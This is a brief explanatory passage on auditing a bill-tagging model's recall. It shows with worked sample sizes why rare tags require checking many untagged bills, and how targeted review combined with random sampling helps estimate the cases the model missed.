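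When a tag is rare, an auditor has to check a large sample of untagged bills. Suppose a model correctly tags 100 bills and leaves 9,900 untagged. If the auditor checks 50 of the untagged bills and finds no missed cases, the model could still have missed more than 500. If the auditor checks 300 and finds none, the model could still have missed nearly 100, so its recall might be only about 50%. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 90%, the auditor would need to check about 2,200 untagged bills and find no missed cases.

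Reviewers can use a keyword search or a second model to pick out untagged bills that are more likely to need the tag, and read those first. This may find many missed cases quickly. To estimate how many remain, they still need to check a random sample of the other untagged bills.
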